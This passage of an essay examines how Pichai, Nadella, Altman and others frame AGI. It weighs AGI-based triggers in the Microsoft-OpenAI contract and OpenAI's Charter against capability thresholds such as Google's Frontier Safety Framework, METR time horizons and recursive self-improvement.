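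Talking about superintelligence also suited Meta's commercial interests. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that spring, and it was offering some researchers enormous pay to join a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. A more ambitious goal could help it recruit even though its current models had fallen behind. Meta also makes its money by showing advertising to people who use its apps in their own time, so a superintelligence for personal life fits its business better than one for the office. Zuckerberg's question about who controls the technology is still a serious one, and neither Pichai's remark nor most definitions of AGI address it. Two systems with the same capabilities could have very different effects if one served a single company and the other served a billion people.

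Zuckerberg and Altman have both moved their goal from AGI to superintelligence. This affects preparation because it makes AGI sound like an intermediate stage, and the systems before it sound even less important. Pichai's approach avoids this effect.

### Nadella's test of economic growth

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that for a company to claim an AGI milestone for itself was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". He proposed economic growth as the measure instead, with "the world growing at 10%" as the benchmark. If AI was going to be like the Industrial Revolution, he argued, it should produce that kind of growth. He expected most of the gains to go to the businesses that used AI.

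Nadella noted that developed economies were growing at about 2% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in about 35 years. At 10% a year, it would double in a little over seven. He argued that a technology whose makers compare it to the Industrial Revolution should have visible effects outside their own tests, but he did not say that a country would have AGI once its growth reached 10%.

Nadella and Pichai agree that a company's announcement of AGI would change little, though Nadella was dismissing a boast while Pichai was warning people not to relax. Nadella's later remarks are also down to earth. A techyes report on the I/O keynote where Hassabis talked about the singularity quotes Nadella calling AI "cognitive amplifier tools". At Davos in January 2026, he warned that the industry would lose "social permission" to use scarce energy if AI did not improve things like health, education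 and business competitiveness.

Microsoft sells software and computing power to companies, so it benefits when people judge AI by what customers get out of it. It also had a financial interest in OpenAI not declaring AGI too readily. But Microsoft still sometimes uses grander terms, as when it set up its own superintelligence team in November 2025.

Nadella's test is a better measure of benefit than most, because it is hard to fake and is based only on what AI does in the world, but it would be a poor signal for when to prepare. New technologies can take decades to raise growth, as electricity did in factories, because businesses have to reorganize around them first. AI could be dangerous for years before growth rose, and some of the worst harms might never appear as growth. A system that could help someone make a pathogen would add almost nothing to the world's output, and people would need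 defenses ready long before growth reached 10%.

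## Where the definition of AGI has consequences

Pichai's remark is weakest where people have made something depend on whether AI has reached AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI did this in a contract worth many billions of dollars, and OpenAI also did it in a safety promise. The remark also relies on the assumptions that "very capable" is clear enough to act on and that AI never reaches a point where it changes the situation qualitatively.

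### The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). This suited OpenAI's mission, since a technology meant to benefit all of humanity should not belong to one investor.

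But the two companies had opposite interests in when AGI arrived, and the definition in OpenAI's Charter was too loose to give them a test both could apply. In December 2024 The Information reported that they had agreed on a financial measure in 2023. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a system had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate returns of about $100 billion for early investors. The wording Willison quotes refers to the "ability to generate" those profits, so OpenAI might not have had to earn the money first. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

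The profit measure has little to do with intelligence. If a rival gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's system could lose any prospect of earning $100 billion without becoming less intelligent.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. That month the companies signed a new agreement, which required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. OpenAI (2025) did not say in its announcement what criteria the panel would use. Some of Microsoft's rights now lasted until fixed dates, but others still depended on the panel's verification.

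In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later Microsoft (2026) announced amended terms without mentioning AGI.

| What Microsoft receives | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| License to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Exclusive hosting of OpenAI's programming interface | Until AGI | Ended; OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
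| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

The revenue payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. (The announcement is only a summary, so a provision about AGI could survive elsewhere in the contract.)

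While the clause lasted, the definition of AGI mattered because it could have moved enormous sums from one company to the other. The companies with the most at stake eventually chose dates and a cap instead, which are much easier to check. This suggests that AGI was a poor trigger for a contract, but it doesn't tell us much about Pichai's argument, which is about preparing for benefits and harms. A safety commitment that depends on AGI is a better test of that argument.

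### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It was concerned that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

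Because this trigger is a forecast, OpenAI would have to act before anyone had built AGI, which is in the spirit of Pichai's advice. But the forecast depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Suppose that in 2026 a careful rival seems likely to build a system that outperforms people at most paid work by 2028, but unlikely to match every human cognitive ability until 2033. OpenAI should already be helping under the Charter's definition, but could go on competing for another five years under Hassabis's.

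The promise would be hard to enforce. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close and whether it was safety-conscious, and could always reply that its own work was further along. OpenAI may also no longer stand by the promise. In April 2026 it published new principles, Altman's *Our principles* (2026), which do not repeat the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may go too far, because Altman did not say that the new principles replaced the Charter.

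Altman did write that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to make sure they had solved serious safety problems before it went further. This cooperation would depend on unsolved safety problems, so nobody would have to estimate how close a rival is to AGI. But it is a weaker commitment than the 2018 promise, since OpenAI could collaborate on safety and still compete on everything else. OpenAI could say whether the 2018 promise still binds it and who would decide that a rival had come close enough to AGI.

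### Measuring specific abilities

In the same document, Altman wrote that society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability". That is close to Pichai's view and has the same weakness. "Very capable" is arguably vaguer than AGI, which is at least defined by comparing machines with people across a wide range of tasks. "Very capable" specifies neither an ability nor a level, so it could describe a pocket calculator doing arithmetic. A company that promised to take precautions once its systems were very capable could postpone those precautions forever without breaking its promise.

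The natural reply is to choose particular abilities, set a level for each and say what will happen when a system reaches it. Google has done this in its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches one of the thresholds when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost as the team.

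Google regularly tests its models and sets an alert level below the threshold for early warning. If a model reaches the threshold, Google is supposed to protect it more strongly against theft, because a thief could use it to build further models. Google also has to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or uses it widely inside the company.

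None of this requires anyone to decide whether the model is AGI. A model's ability to write good novels, for example, wouldn't show whether it had reached the threshold. Google can also look for evidence in its own software development. In October 2026 it said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). If so, Google had not fully automated this work, though the figure doesn't measure how much the humans contributed.

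The threshold still has gaps. A model that could do everything a research team does, but at ten times the cost, would fall short of it, even though a government that wanted results quickly might pay. Google also writes the thresholds, runs the tests and can revise the policy. These are serious problems, but people can debate them in specific terms, which would be harder if the standard were "very capable".

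The independent evaluator METR uses a measure called the time horizon to track how quickly AI abilities are changing. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model succeeds half the time.

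In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, as METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Going from one hour to 27 takes nearly five doublings, so over those 20 months the horizon doubled about every four months. (The change of tasks makes this a rough comparison. METR's own estimate of the current pace is a doubling every 3.6 months.)

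This measure gives a definite meaning to Pichai's prediction that AI in three years will be much more powerful than it is today. But whether a horizon at 50% success is adequate depends on the use. An attacker who can try a hundred times may accept a system that fails half the time, while a hospital would not. The measure also covers a narrow range of work and provides little information about persuasion or biology, so it cannot replace separate thresholds for those dangers.

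### Scoring AGI itself

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to make AGI measurable. Their score is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. It covers ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

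GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%, up from GPT-4's 27%. It earned the full 10% each for mathematics and for reading and writing, but still got zero for storing long-term memories. This breakdown is more useful than "not yet AGI" because it shows where the system is weak.

This measure is less useful for deciding when to prepare. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so the most striking advance of 2026, a system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, cannot score any higher on that ability than a system that can do a well-educated adult's mathematics. The score records how much of the human range a system covers, but danger and benefit often come from how far it goes beyond that range in one area.

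The equal weights are another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to favor breadth but accept that other weights are possible. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. The theory behind the score describes people, who tend to be strong in other mental abilities if they are strong in one. This is much less true of AI systems, whose abilities are uneven.

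An AGI score could still turn out to be a better guide than thresholds for specific abilities if serious harms appeared only as systems approached 100% and had little to do with any single ability. But if the harms came from systems with low total scores and one or two exceptional skills, specific thresholds would work better. The influence operations that OpenAI reported in October 2026 fit this pattern, but they did limited damage, and there have been too few serious cases to show which guide is better.

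### Recursive self-improvement

Thresholds work best when progress is steady enough for people to respond. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of its successors and each successor speeds up the work further, could leave too little time to respond. Suppose again that a dangerous system is six years off and defenses take four years to build. If AI research now doubled its pace and defensive work did not, the system would arrive in three years, a year before the defenses were ready, even if work on them began today.

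In May 2026 the hosts of Hard Fork asked Pichai whether labs could do this safely. He called progress "a continuum" and said AI was not there yet in the sense people usually mean. He said getting there would bring "a next level of acceleration" and have many implications. When they asked whether Google had a plan for that moment, he said responsible labs approaching it would consult widely outside their own organizations. "We all have to avoid race conditions at those stages of AGI," he added.

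This qualifies what he said in 2023, when he seemed to expect a series of advances with no decisive moment. Now he was describing a stage at which labs should behave differently. But that stage is defined by an ability that a system could have without being AGI. To Vima reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that systems based on language models will never rival human intelligence. Even if LeCun is right, such systems might become good enough at coding and running experiments to greatly speed up AI research.

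The reverse, AGI that couldn't do AI research, is much less likely. AI research is cognitive work that people do, so a system that could do all such work could do AI research too. On a demanding definition like Hassabis's, AI would probably be speeding up its own development before anyone could call it AGI. Pichai has mostly moved the threshold from the AGI label to that ability, and someone who waited for the label would probably miss the moment he was worried about.

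"Recursive self-improvement" is becoming a label too. In August 2026 Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called it the core logic behind the industry's capital spending, as 鲍 reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Sekhon said AI was still far from true recursive self-improvement, in which a model redesigns its whole architecture by itself. 鲍 also wrote there that the concept was rapidly replacing AGI as the industry's favorite. Pichai later said on another podcast that AI agents and human researchers were working together in a transitional phase, still a long way from an autonomous end state, according to 龙 in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*.

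Then in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The month before, Google had reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt. Both statements may be true, since AI could be doing work that Google would otherwise have needed more people to do. But a rule that applied "once recursive self-improvement begins" would already be in force under Kavukcuoglu's definition, while under Sekhon's it would not take effect for years.

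Recursive self-improvement also complicates Pichai's wish to avoid a race. Altman has written that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", as Desmarais reported. If AGI is only one point along a continuum, being first to reach it matters little, and playing it down might calm the competition. But the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement might pull ahead of everyone else. Pichai seems to feel this pressure. In the later podcast he said that better models help to build better successors, and that keeping enough computing power to stay at the frontier was non-negotiable.

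Labs have begun some of the wider consultation he called for. In June 2026, as AI came closer to designing its own successors, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier AI development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz (2026) reported. Some critics doubted the premise, according to the headline of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In September OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Amodei wanted the US government to mediate such cooperation or at least enable it. These talks started without anyone having to declare AGI, though they are still far from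 an agreement to slow down.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

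So Anthropic triggered one of its own safety commitments without using the word AGI, and before the full effect had appeared. This is a strong example of Pichai's argument. But Anthropic made the judgment itself, in a document for investors, some of whom would welcome news that its progress was accelerating. Some outside support comes from METR, which had estimated five days earlier that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other people can't easily check the estimate.

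Doubling the pace once is not yet recursive self-improvement, because a better programming tool could also speed up research, after which progress would continue at the new rate. Recursive self-improvement requires the gains to compound. A sign of this would be time horizons that keep doubling faster with each generation of models, even when computing power and research staff grow no faster than before. If the doubling time settles at around three or four months, progress will still be very fast, but people will be able to plan for it. But if the doubling time keeps shrinking, people will have to finish most of their preparations before they can be sure the preparations are needed.
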